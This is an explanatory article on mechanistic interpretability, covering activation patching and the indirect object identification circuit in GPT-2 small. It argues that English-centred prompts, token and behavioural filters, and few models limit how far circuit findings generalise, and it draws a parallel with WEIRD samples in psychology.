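# How narrow language sampling limits the generality of interpretability findings

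## What a circuit is and how researchers find one

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by finding the internal parts that cause it. For a language model, the explanation is usually a circuit, which is a set of connected components that together produce one behaviour, such as choosing the right name to end a sentence. Researchers have traced circuits for gendered pronouns, number comparison, Python code completion and a fair number of other small tasks. Most of this work used English prompts and a handful of models, but people often repeat the results as facts about language models in general. The results may hold that broadly, but Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, found it unclear whether circuit findings carry over to other settings, including the same task in a second language.

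### The parts of a language model

A language model takes in text and outputs a guess at what comes next. The text is split into tokens, which *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes as units that can match whole words or parts of words. "Mary" is a single token for GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI, while a rarer name may take three. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token from the ones before it, over an enormous quantity of text.

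Almost all such models are transformers, and circuit researchers mostly picture a transformer the way *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it. Each token first becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, at its own position in the text. Every layer then reads that vector and adds something to it. The running total, called the residual stream, is the original vector plus everything that earlier layers have added, so a later layer can cancel an earlier contribution only by adding its opposite.

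Two kinds of component add to the residual stream. An attention head moves information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. It gives each earlier token a weight (the head "attends" to tokens with high weights), reads from the residual stream at those tokens' positions, and writes the result into the residual stream at the current position. An MLP, the feed-forward part of a layer, transforms the information at each position separately, using many simple units called neurons. GPT-2 small, the smallest model of its family, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLPs.

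After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Exponentiating the logits and scaling the results to sum to one gives probabilities, so the difference between two tokens' logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If the logit for "Mary" is 3 higher than the logit for "John", "Mary" is about 20 times as probable, regardless of the other tokens' logits. Researchers like to measure the logit difference because the residual stream is a sum, so each component makes a roughly additive contribution to the difference.

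### Activation patching on one pair of sentences

A head may attend strongly to "Mary" even if the model's output doesn't depend on that head. The standard way to check is activation patching, an intervention in which researchers copy an internal value from one run of the model into another and see whether the output changes.

The method needs a minimal pair, two prompts that differ only in the feature under study. Take "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Now change the second "John" to "Mary", and the right continuation becomes "John". *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) uses exactly this pair to study six different models. Every other token stays where it was. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, divide the procedure into three runs (the numbers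 here are invented):

1. **Clean run.** The researcher runs the model on the original prompt and stores the output of each head. The logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" comes to 3.
2. **Corrupted run.** The researcher runs the altered prompt and takes the same difference, still "Mary" minus "John". It comes to −2, because "John" is now the better answer.
3. **Patched run.** The researcher runs the altered prompt again, but at one chosen head discards the output and inserts the one from the clean run. All later layers recompute with this value in place. The difference comes to 1.

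The effect of the patch is the share of the gap that it closes:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}} = \frac{1 - (-2)}{3 - (-2)} = 0.6$$

Copying this head's output undid 60% of the change. A head with no part in the task would leave the difference at −2 and score 0. A head that lowered the difference to −2.5 would score −0.1, and real models do contain heads that make the right answer less likely. The researcher repeats the third run for each of the 144 heads to map which ones matter.

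Researchers can also copy values from the corrupted run into the clean one. This tests which components are necessary to keep a behaviour, whereas copying clean values into the corrupted run tests which are sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe two heads that do the same job, either of which is enough. Corrupting one has no effect because the other still does the job, while restoring one brings the behaviour back. If the job requires both heads, corrupting one breaks the behaviour, and restoring only one doesn't bring it back.

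More important for work across languages, patching only detects components whose output depends on what differs between the two prompts. In the pair above, that is the identity of the repeated name. Both prompts are in English and both call for a name, so any component that handles those facts has the same output in both runs and goes undetected. Heimersheim and Nanda show how changing the language changes what patching finds. To study how a model completes "The Colosseum is in", one can patch in values from a sentence about the Louvre, which locates the parts that deal with the landmark. Patching from an Italian sentence about the Colosseum should instead locate where the model stores the language of the prompt. They add that patching supports no conclusions about behaviour outside the distribution of prompts used.

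### Ablation, faithfulness, directions and sparse autoencoders

Ablation means removing or neutralising a component to see whether the behaviour degrades. Zero ablation replaces the component's output with zeros. This is crude because later layers may depend on the output's usual average size. Many researchers therefore prefer mean ablation, which substitutes the average output over a reference set of prompts. This removes whatever varies across the reference set and keeps whatever is constant.

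Faithfulness is how much of the full model's behaviour a proposed circuit reproduces on its own. Researchers measure it by ablating everything outside the circuit and comparing the resulting logit difference with the full model's.

A direction is a line in the model's internal space along which one property varies. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found an example in Gemma 2B, a small model from Google. One attention head writes the subject's grammatical number along a single direction, with singular subjects on one side and plural subjects on the other. Neurons in later MLPs then select the verb form accordingly. A researcher who has found a direction can add or subtract a multiple of it and check whether the verb changes.

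A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a tool for finding many such properties at once without naming them in advance. It is a small second network that takes a vector $x$ from inside the model, expands it into a much longer list of numbers $f$, and rebuilds the vector from that list. In the notation of *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026):

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

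Here $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$, rewarding an accurate copy $\hat{x}$ and penalising having many entries of $f$ active together. *Position* (2025) motivates this penalty by noting that a body of text may span a huge number of concepts, but any one sentence contains few. Each entry of $f$ is a feature, which ideally corresponds to something a person can name.

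### The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small

The best-known circuit in a language model comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small. In this task, as in the example about Mary and John, two names appear, one of them returns as the giver, and the model should output the other. Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

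Wang and colleagues concluded that the model finds all the names, rules out the one that occurs twice, and outputs the remaining one. They attributed this to 26 attention heads in seven classes.

| Class of head | Number | Role in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate Token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and record where it stood |
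| Previous Token | 2 | At "went", store the fact that "John" came just before |
| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", attend to "went" and so detect the repetition by another route |
| S-Inhibition | 4 | At the final "to", collect the repetition signal and turn the Name Movers away from "John" |
| Name Mover | 3 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | 2 | Do the same, but lower the score of the name |
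| Backup Name Mover | 8 | Contribute little until someone ablates the Name Movers, then take over |

They found these heads by working backwards from the output with path patching, a finer version of patching. An ordinary patch affects everything downstream of the head, but path patching lets the change reach only one chosen receiver. It therefore separates a head that acts on the output directly from one that acts through another head. Three heads in layers 9 and 10, the Name Movers, raised the logit difference directly. Four heads in layers 7 and 8, the S-Inhibition Heads, controlled where those three attended, and another round of patching found the heads that influenced those four. When Zhang and Nanda later used ordinary patching on one whole head at a time, with the corruption described above and the logit difference as the metric, they detected only one of the three Name Movers and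 three of the four S-Inhibition Heads.

Wang and colleagues also checked what the heads do. When they simulated a Name Mover attending fully to a name, that name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. They tested the S-Inhibition Heads by patching in their outputs from sentences with different names or a different name order. The signal had two parts, the repeated name's identity and its position, and position had more than twice the effect. This is a slightly odd way to solve the problem, and the model's answers alone would not have revealed it.

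The circuit's faithfulness was 87%, with the average logit difference falling by only 0.46 when researchers ablated everything else. The circuit did less well on other tests. Ablating all three Name Movers in the full model reduced the logit difference by just 5%, which led researchers to the backup heads. They also searched for and found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, by up to 3.09 logits, so the 26 heads leave out something the model uses.

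The 87% figure also depends on the method of measurement and the choice of prompts. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the measurement with small changes of method. When they ablated connections instead of whole heads, at the token positions that the circuit specifies, the median score rose well above 100%, meaning that the circuit outperformed the full model. Scores were consistently higher when the giver's name came first in the opening clause. Scores for individual prompts varied widely, and Miller and colleagues judged the circuit faithful on average but not for many single sentences. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, offer an explanation. They traced a separate circuit for each prompt. In GPT-2, the circuits fell into clusters that depended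 heavily on the order of the names, and the same heads received different signals in different clusters. In Pythia, another small English-language model, the circuits responded more to details of wording. "The IOI circuit" is therefore something of an average over several mechanisms, even within English.

### What Wang and colleagues sampled

The study covered one model and one language. The sentences came from 15 templates, each used with the two names in either order. Wang and colleagues filled the templates with 100 English first names and a hand-made list of 20 common words for places and objects. Each of these words was a single token, because the averaging in mean ablation needs sentences whose positions line up. The templates closely resemble each other. All 15 join the two names with "and" and stop right after "to". Thirteen are about giving something, and two are about saying something.

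The method narrows the result further. Wang and colleagues did not intervene on the MLPs, though they noted that the model fails at the task when all MLPs after the first layer are removed. They also took their ablation averages from sentences with the same template and three unrelated names. This removes information about which name occurred twice but keeps whatever the template holds constant, including the grammar, the cue that a name should follow and, presumably, the fact that the text is English. The 87% therefore measures how well 26 heads choose between two names while the rest of the model still supplies an English sentence frame. This was a sensible way to isolate the choice of name, but it leaves out much of what a model has to do differently in another language.

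Wang and colleagues' explanation was incomplete even for slightly different English sentences. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names occurred twice, the share of wrong answers rose from 0.7% to 23%, and some heads attended in ways that their analysis did not cover. In a first look at GPT-2 medium, the next model up, they found heads acting directly on the output that attended to neither name. They acknowledged that their study was narrow and compared their model to the organisms that biologists study to learn about other species. The sentences have changed little in the four years since. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) uses twelve English templates and 149 first names, again all single tokens.

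### How languages differ

Verb inflection is the most familiar of the language differences that directly affect experiments of this kind. English changes "walk" to "walked", while Chinese leaves the verb as it is. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) built an experiment around this contrast in *The Same But Different*. Spanish changes its verbs for person and number far more than English does, so a component that selects verb endings is needed often in Spanish but not in Chinese.

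Word order matters because a language model predicts the next token from the tokens before it. The IOI prompts depend on English allowing the recipient to come last, after a preposition that marks it. Japanese normally puts the recipient before the verb and marks it with a particle after the name, so a prompt that stops just before the recipient does not yet include the word for "gave". An experimenter has to redesign the test for Japanese, which makes it a slightly different test. A mechanism that relies on the position of a repeated name could also behave differently in a language that arranges names differently.

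The tokens two languages can have in common depend on their scripts. "Mary", "Мэри" and "玛丽", for example, share no characters. A head that copies whatever it attends to might not be affected by a change of script, but a neuron that responds to particular English strings would be.

The number of tokens per word also varies, because tokenisers (the programs that cut text into tokens) tend to keep common English words whole and split words of many other languages. If a name takes three tokens, there is no single position to patch and no single logit to compare. To avoid this problem, Ferrando and Costa-jussà chose models with an unusually large vocabulary and discarded the Spanish words that were still split. This simplifies the experiment but limits it to Spanish words that the tokeniser keeps whole, as it does common English words.

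Languages also differ in the amount of training text available, which is vast for English and tiny for most of the world's languages. A model may perform a task poorly in a language it has seen little of, leaving researchers no reliable behaviour to trace. A language whose grammar is very different from that of English often also has another script and much less training text, so if its circuit looks different, the cause is hard to identify.

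IOI is a fairly easy case, because some languages can express it almost word for word, and Zhang and colleagues found a very similar circuit for it in Chinese. Many behaviours do not translate as directly, and researchers cannot use GPT-2 small to study them in other languages because its training text was nearly all English. Its IOI circuit has 26 heads that pick out "Mary" in 15 kinds of English sentence, but it is unclear what that finding implies about a model completing a sentence in Turkish.

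## How studies end up with English, few tasks and few models

Wang and colleagues studied one model, one language and 15 templates, which is typical for the field. Research on language models focuses heavily on English, and interpretability research seems to do so even more.

### Counts of languages in published research

The best-known count comes from *Square One Bias in NLP* (Ruder, Vulić and Søgaard, 2022), which classified the 461 oral papers at the 2021 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), a leading conference on language processing. Of these, 69.4% evaluated only on English. In the interpretability track, 16 of 18 papers (88.9%) did. The study also looked at ten papers from that year's BlackboxNLP, an interpretability workshop, and nine considered only English. The two interpretability samples are tiny and predate the IOI circuit, so they don't measure current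 work.

Ruder and colleagues' explanation is less dated than their numbers. The field's standard experiment uses a standard model, English data and an accuracy score. Most researchers who depart from it change one dimension at a time, so those who study many languages report accuracy, and those who study a model's internals stay with English. Fewer than 1% of the papers combined two or more of multilinguality, fairness and interpretability. Each choice is sensible by itself because it limits how many things vary at once, but the combinations are rarely studied.

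Research on AI safety also leans towards English. Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, collected nearly 300 publications from ACL venues between 2020 and 2024 and discarded the 28% that did not concern safety. English-only papers rose from 6 in 2020 to 118 in 2024, while all others rose from 1 to 35. The English-only share was about the same in 2024 (77%) as in 2023 (76%). Chinese came second, with roughly a tenth as many papers as English. Of the English-only papers, 50.6% never named the language they studied, whereas every paper on other languages did. Readers of those English-only papers have to work out from the datasets that the findings about "language models" concern English.

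*Explainability and Interpretability of Multilingual Large Language Models* (Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen, 2025) surveys more than 220 papers and reports a considerable skew against low-resource languages, meaning those with little digital text. Researchers often study these languages with simple, off-the-shelf techniques. The survey describes many of the circuit studies as case studies with no broadly general finding, partly because tracing a circuit takes so much computation and labour. It covers only multilingual work, so it cannot show how much interpretability research is English-only.

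Nobody seems to have published a count of the languages studied in circuit papers. The closest available review, *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026), covers 337 papers on grammar in transformers up to July 2025. In that review, 66% of the studies used only models of a single language, the vast majority of them English, while 20% used multilingual models and 14% used both. Four models (BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa and mBERT) accounted for 62% of the results, and BERT alone for 30%. The review classes 140 of the papers as mechanistic, but that category includes any study of a model's internal dynamics, and only 19% of the work used interventions. The share of English among circuit papers could therefore be higher or lower than in the review.

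### Choosing a model and a prompt

Much of the narrowing happens before anyone thinks about languages, partly because some methods need so much computation. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, compared three ways of finding circuits. The most direct one ablates each connection between components separately and reruns the model each time. GPT-2 small has 32,491 such connections and the larger models in their study have about a million, so they used this method only on GPT-2 and relied on faster approximations elsewhere. A researcher who wants the most direct evidence therefore has good reason to pick a small model, and because the familiar ones, GPT-2 and Pythia, are English models, other languages can be left out without anyone deciding to exclude them.

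Precedent narrows the choice of tasks in much the same way. A new method is easier to check on a task whose circuit others have already traced. Franco and colleagues tested their new tracing method on IOI, number comparison and gendered pronouns, all of which had published circuits. They call IOI a canonical benchmark and cite 14 earlier works in support.

Templates supply the aligned pairs of prompts that most patching methods need. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) notes that many circuit-discovery methods are tested on template-based tasks, where a suitable altered prompt is easier to define than in ordinary text. These templates can be quite unlike ordinary text. In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) studied verb agreement with translations of a single pattern, "Conjugation of the verb [infinitive] in present tense: [pronoun]", which the model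 should complete with the verb. They chose this wording because it gave the correct form the highest probability in preliminary tests, and they acknowledge that it gives up naturalness for control. The prompt reads like an entry in a grammar book, and a model might well handle it differently from an ordinary sentence containing the verb.

### How filters remove words, prompts and languages

Researchers then discard the material that the method cannot handle. Gidi and colleagues kept a verb only if its two forms differed only in the final token. The Spanish forms "escondo" and "escondes" (I hide, you hide) pass, because the tokeniser cuts them into es-con-do and es-con-des. The forms "conozco" and "conoces" (I know, you know) fail, because they become con-oz-co and con-oces. "Conocer" is irregular, and irregular verbs probably fail more often because more than their ending changes. If so,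 the remaining verbs make Spanish look more regular than it is. The remaining verbs also differ between models, because each model has its own tokeniser.

English studies face the same constraint, though it usually limits them less. Rai and colleagues required numbers to be single tokens in their addition task. Qwen2.5, a Chinese model, splits most two- and three-digit numbers into multiple tokens, which is one reason they could study addition only in Meta's Llama 3.1.

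A behavioural filter is the rule that only prompts the model answers correctly go into the analysis. The rule has an obvious justification, since it makes little sense to look for the mechanism of a behaviour that the model doesn't have. It can also remove a language almost entirely. Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, investigated how three multilingual models recall facts such as the capital of France. They tried every suitable phrasing of each fact and kept the fact if the model completed at least one phrasing exactly. These are the numbers of facts that remained:

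| Language | XGLM | EuroLLM | mT5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,812 | 2,332 | 1,543 |
| Vietnamese | 1,646 | 779 | 993 |
| Spanish | 1,380 | 1,913 | 1,192 |
| Russian | 830 | 1,680 | 683 |
| Arabic | 811 | 1,790 | 488 |
| Turkish | 418 | 799 | 1,058 |
| Ukrainian | 213 | 1,244 | 456 |
| Korean | 116 (excluded) | 308 | 630 |
| Hebrew | 13 (excluded) | 107 (excluded) | 565 |
| Persian | 7 (excluded) | 31 (excluded) | 406 |
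| Japanese | 6 (excluded) | 42 (excluded) | 358 |

XGLM and EuroLLM were not trained on Hebrew or Persian, so their low numbers in those languages are expected. The low Japanese number is harder to explain this way because both models were trained on Japanese. XGLM kept 6 facts in Japanese but 213 in Ukrainian, which is outside its official training set.

Word order is probably part of the reason some languages drop out of the sample. XGLM and EuroLLM continue a text from left to right, so Fierro and colleagues could use only phrasings that end with the answer. A Japanese sentence normally ends with its verb, which leaves few such phrasings. mT5 can fill a gap anywhere in a sentence, so the researchers could use all phrasings and kept 358 Japanese facts. The model was also trained differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate word order. Four of the eleven languages normally put the verb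 last (Turkish, Korean, Persian and Japanese), and of these only Turkish remains for XGLM.

The agreement study by Gidi and colleagues began with 34 languages, all but five of them (Chinese, Hindi, Persian, Turkish and Urdu) European. They kept a language for a given model if at least 50 prompts passed both the token filter and the behavioural filter. Irish, Persian, Slovenian, Ukrainian and Welsh did not qualify in any model, which left 29. Coverage in individual models was lower still, and BLOOM and the Llama models had the most gaps.

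Losing Slovenian and Ukrainian changes little about the range of grammars, because both have close relatives among the 29 remaining languages. The loss of Irish and Welsh matters more, because they were the only languages of the 34 that normally put the verb before the subject. The template may have contributed to their loss, since it gives the pronoun first and has the model supply the verb after it, an order that is usual in English but unusual in Irish. A model that failed this test might have done better with a prompt designed for Irish.

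The languages that remain after a behavioural filter are mostly those the model handles well. Graichen and colleagues pooled 1,557 accuracy scores from 76 studies and 113 languages, and ranked the languages on an established scale of digital support. Accuracy was about 7 percentage points higher with each step up the scale. The filter therefore tends to remove languages from the bottom of the scale, where findings based on English most need testing.

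The filter also selects within each language. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a model uses its English machinery for 30 of 100 Welsh verbs and gets 27 right. For the other 70 it uses a separate, much less accurate mechanism and gets 7 right. The filter keeps the 34 correct verbs, and 27 of them, or 79%, use the English machinery. A researcher would conclude that Welsh and English mostly share a mechanism, although the model uses the shared mechanism for only 30% of Welsh verbs. The bias could also run the other way, if the correct answers were mainly memorised Welsh phrases. It is hard to know which without looking at the failures. Gidi and colleagues claim only to describe the circuitry behind successful conjugation.

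Behavioural filters also narrow studies in English, because they limit researchers to tasks the chosen model can do. GPT-2 small scored 0% on Rai and colleagues' addition prompts and at most 54.6% on a task about which object is in which box, so their study includes GPT-2 small circuits for only two of its four tasks.

The tools used to interpret a circuit can add a further bias toward English. Many sparse autoencoders were trained mostly on English text. Franco and colleagues had a language model describe the signals that pass between components, based on passages from the Pile, a largely English collection. Few of those passages would help describe a signal that responds mainly to Turkish suffixes.

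### How much circuits vary within English

The IOI circuit, as already noted, varies with the English prompt. Rai and colleagues measured such variation in four common tasks, IOI among them. They wrote 32 variants of the tasks, all in English apart from sums in bare digits. Each variant kept the task and changed one thing, such as the order of the names or the number of people. For every variant they found a circuit from 600 prompts, keeping the 5% of connections with the highest estimated effect, and tested it on 200 new ones. Then they tested each circuit on the other variants. The question was how much faithfulness is lost when variant $j$ has to make do with the circuit from variant $i$:

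$$\Delta_{i \to j} = f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j)$$

Here $f(C, D)$ is the faithfulness of circuit $C$ on the prompts $D$, where 1 means the circuit performs as well as the full model and 0 means it performs like a model with everything ablated. Scores vary somewhat with the choice of test prompts, so a transfer counted as failed only if the drop in score was larger than resampling the prompts could produce (typically about 5.6 points on a 100-point scale).

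Of 136 pairs of variants, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in one direction and 7 in neither. None of the seven pairs for IOI in GPT-2 small, which has the best-known circuit, transferred in both directions. On prompts that name the giver first, the circuit found on those prompts reached a faithfulness of 0.85, while the circuit found on prompts that name the recipient first reached 0.52. On recipient-first prompts, the giver-first circuit did almost as well as the circuit found on them (0.55 against 0.59). A one-way result could mean that one mechanism contains the other, or that the two partly overlap.

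The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the strongest evidence for different mechanisms. The table shows the faithfulness of each borrowed circuit in percent, with the score of the variant's own circuit in brackets. In the box task, the prompt lists objects with their boxes and ends with a question about what one box contains.

| Model and task | Variants A and B | A's circuit on B | B's circuit on A | Overlap |
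|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | Names; letters | 56 (83) | 60 (73) | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1, IOI | Names; letters | 78 (92) | 79 (90) | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5, IOI | Names; letters | 76 (84) | 66 (93) | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1, IOI | Three people; extra sentence | 91 (98) | 73 (98) | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.1, boxes | Answer 1st in list; 8th | 52 (91) | 79 (97) | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5, boxes | Answer 3rd in list; 8th | 39 (93) | 96 (108) | 0.46 |
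| Qwen2.5, boxes | Answer 4th in list; 8th | 63 (93) | 92 (98) | 0.48 |

Some of these failures are marginal. In the last row, the drop from 98 to 92 barely exceeds the noise threshold of 5.3 points. The failure after replacing names with letters, such as "John" and "Mary" with "Person X" and "Person Y", is more convincing because it occurred in all three models. All three answered at least 98.8% of the prompts correctly in both versions, so a difference in difficulty can't explain the result.

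The overlap in the last column is the number of connections that appear in both circuits, divided by the number that appear in either. Two random sets of 5% of the connections would have an overlap of about 0.026, since they would share 0.25% of all connections and together cover 9.75%. The lowest overlap in the table, 0.30, is more than ten times that, yet neither circuit in that pair could replace the other. At the upper end, Rai and colleagues split the prompts of a single variant in half and found a circuit for each half. The two circuits had an overlap of just 0.58, although the prompts differed only in the words in the slots. Overlap also did little to predict transfer, with a median of 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways and 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way.

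A circuit can have high faithfulness and still be a mixture of mechanisms. Rai and colleagues combined addition and the box task in one dataset for Llama 3.1. The circuit for addition scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on boxes, and the circuit for boxes scored 0.60 on boxes and 0.12 on addition. A single circuit from the mixed dataset scored 0.92 and 0.70. Nearly all of its connections came from one or both of the separate circuits, so it was essentially the two combined. The effect did not appear in every mixture they tried. But a researcher who pooled prompts in several languages and found one faithful circuit could wrongly call it multilingual, when it might combine separate circuits for different languages.

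Their remedy, data-driven circuit discovery, sorts the prompts before looking for a circuit. For each prompt, they estimate how much every connection contributes to the answer and keep the connections that account for 99% of the total. They compress the result to 20 numbers per prompt, group prompts with similar numbers, and find a separate circuit for each group. This worked fairly well on the seven pairs above. All the IOI prompts and 87–99% of the box prompts landed in groups dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random assignment. However, the researchers had fixed the number of groups in advance. For pairs that transferred in at least one direction, the method did not consistently find more structure than random grouping.

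Franco and colleagues need no such sorting, because they trace each prompt separately. Their method starts from the score that decides how strongly an attention head at position $d$ attends to position $s$. That score splits into separate channels:

$$\text{score}(d, s) = \sum_k \sigma_k \, (x_d \cdot u_k)(v_k \cdot x_s)$$

The vectors $x_d$ and $x_s$ come from the residual stream at the two positions, and the directions $u_k$ and $v_k$ and the strengths $\sigma_k$ come from the head's own weights. Each combination of earlier component and channel contributes separately to the score. The method removes the most influential contributions until the head stops attending to $s$, records what it removed, and repeats the procedure for the heads that made those contributions. It needs only one run of the model and no altered prompt, so it doesn't require aligned pairs. The behavioural filter remains,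 because the study traced only prompts that the model answered correctly.

This method helped explain further why name order matters in GPT-2. When the giver comes first, four heads mark the recipient with a signal automatically described as "second item in a parallel pair", and a Name Mover Head in layer 9 uses that signal. When the recipient comes first, the signal would mark the giver instead, and the same head relies on vaguer cues about parallel structure. A language model wrote these descriptions, so they are only suggestive.

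Franco and colleagues traced indirect object identification (IOI) in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese in mGPT, a multilingual model, and grouped the circuits by similarity. The circuits separated first by name order and then by language. An English prompt and a French prompt with the same name order had more similar circuits than two English prompts with different name orders.

A difference between languages therefore means little until one knows how large the differences within a language are. Suppose a researcher finds that the English and Turkish circuits for some task overlap at 0.38. Compared with chance, at 0.026, this looks like extensive sharing. Compared with two halves of the same English dataset, at 0.58, it looks like a sizeable difference between the languages. Yet 0.38 is also what Llama 3.1 gives when "Mary" becomes "Person Y", with no change of language at all. (The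 figures depend on the model, the method and the size of the circuit, so a real study would need its own.)

Translation makes the problem worse because it often also changes word order, which can alter a circuit even within English. To attribute a difference to language, a researcher needs circuits from several wordings in each language, and the circuits have to differ more between languages than within them. Matching the wordings helps where the languages allow it. When Franco and colleagues compared only prompts with the same template and name order, the remaining distance between circuits rose with the grammatical distance between the languages, with a correlation of 0.83. That figure comes from six pairs of languages, all from western Europe, whose sentences line up almost word for word.

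## What psychology learned from unrepresentative samples

Psychologists spent decades drawing conclusions about people in general from experiments on American students. Arnett (2008), in *The neglected 95%*, examined six leading journals of the American Psychological Association and found that authors, participants and editors were mostly American, although Americans make up less than 5% of the world's population. Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010), in *The weirdest people in the world?*, give Arnett's figures for 2003 to 2007, when 68% of participants came from the United States and 96% from Western industrialised countries, which have about 12% of the world's people. In the leading journal of social psychology, 67% of the American samples consisted entirely of undergraduates taking psychology courses.

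Henrich and colleagues coined the now common term WEIRD (Western, Educated, Industrialised, Rich and Democratic) for these participants. They accepted that a narrow sample does little harm if people hardly vary in the trait being studied, or if the sample lies near the middle of the human range. But their review of experiments comparing populations found large differences in many areas, with Americans often at one end of the range. They still expected a great deal of human psychology to be universal, but argued that nobody could tell from the available data which parts were.

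Henrich and colleagues give the example of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. Students in industrialised countries typically offer 40–50% and often reject offers below about 30%. In 2000, the theorists Nowak, Page and Sigmund built an evolutionary model of the game, which matched the students' behaviour only if players knew each other's reputations. They concluded that humans had evolved a sense of fairness suited to a world in which reputation matters. Later experiments in 23 small-scale societies found groups that made low offers and did not reject them, much as the model had predicted without reputation. Henrich and colleagues argue that if the same theorists had worked only with data from the Tsimane, who farm and forage in the Bolivian Amazon, they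 would have seen no reason to add reputation, so the choice of participants determined which theory looked right.

### The Müller-Lyer illusion

The best-known WEIRD example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length end in short fins. The line whose fins splay outwards looks longer than the line whose fins fold back over it. In the 1960s, Marshall Segall, Donald Campbell and Melville Herskovits showed the figure to nearly 2,000 people in 16 groups, most of them in Africa, and varied the lengths to find when people judged the lines equal. American undergraduates did so when the shorter-looking line was about a fifth longer than the other, while for San foragers of the Kalahari the required difference was indistinguishable from zero.

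Segall's team suggested that people who grow up among carpentered corners learn to interpret the fins in the Müller-Lyer illusion as corners seen in depth. Henrich and colleagues found this plausible, and asked which psychological processes anyone could safely assume to be universal if even basic vision varied so much.

The example now looks much weaker. Amir and Firestone (2025) re-examined the original study in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*. The groups at the two ends of the range, 30 American students and 46 San, were among the smallest. Segall's team had also dropped participants whose answers looked confused or biased, including anyone who picked the longer-looking line every time, as a person with a strong illusion might well do. These rules removed more than half the participants in some groups. With everyone included, the Zulu group would have come close to the Western ones. Housing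 also didn't fit the results very well. The Bété of the Ivory Coast had rectangular houses, doors and windows but saw only a weak illusion, while the Zulu, who mostly lived in round huts, scored slightly above average.

Amir and Firestone also describe experiments in which carpentry could hardly have played a part. Nine children in north India who were born blind from cataracts saw the illusion within hours of gaining clear sight through surgery. Henrich and colleagues had objected that the group was tiny and that some of the children might have seen a little earlier in life. Amir and Firestone reply that all nine would agree by chance only once in 512 times. People born blind also experience the illusion when they trace raised lines with a finger. This evidence makes it very unlikely that carpentered rooms create the illusion, though its strength could still differ between populations.

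The wider dispute about vision continues. *Major urban-rural differences in perception of a visual illusion* concerns the Coffer illusion, an image that contains both rectangles and circles. 97% of the American and British participants saw only rectangles or saw them first, while 96% of the Himba participants from traditional villages in Namibia saw only circles or saw them first. Scientific American's *Why a Classic Psychology Theory about Vision Has Fallen Apart* notes that attributing this difference to the shapes of buildings would take more research.

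The errors in the Müller-Lyer study are easy to repeat when comparing languages. Segall's colleagues often worked through interpreters and weren't always sure what participants had understood, and one experimenter admitted to an impulse to correct unexpected answers. Baumard and Sperber (2010), in *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?*, raised a related worry that people in different places may interpret economic games differently. Likewise, if a circuit study translates an English template, an apparent difference between the languages could arise because the original prompt is idiomatic and the translation is awkward.

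### English as the default language of cognitive science

About one person in six speaks some English, but it is only one of roughly 7,000 languages. *Over-reliance on English hinders cognitive science* (Blasi, Henrich and colleagues, 2022) collects cases in which researchers mistook a habit of English speakers for a property of the human mind. For example, the textbook finding that people remember the end of a list best holds for English speakers, but speakers of languages like Japanese tend to remember the beginning better, even when the list consists of pictures. The likely reason is word order. English usually puts the most important word of a phrase early, while Japanese puts it at the end, so a Japanese listener has to keep the earlier words in memory for longer.

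Another supposed universal was a ranking of the senses by how well language describes them, with sight first and smell last. A study of 20 languages found 13 different rankings, and only English matched the predicted order better than chance.

People can also reach the same answer in different ways. English speakers usually locate nearby objects with "left" and "right", while speakers of Guugu Yimithirr, an Australian language, use directions such as north and south. Speakers of either kind of language may point correctly towards a distant place. But their timing and gestures suggest that people used to left and right work out the direction step by step, which takes longer than recalling it from a memory that already contains compass directions. An experiment that recorded only where people pointed would have missed this difference. Accuracy scores are similarly weak evidence about circuits,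 because a model that answers correctly in English and Turkish may be using one mechanism or two.

Blasi and colleagues were also sceptical of language models as models of the mind. English has fairly rigid word order, which makes the next word easier to predict. Many other languages use word endings to show who did what and allow freer word order, so prediction may matter less to their speakers. A system trained to predict the next word may therefore be a better model of English speakers than of people who speak those languages.

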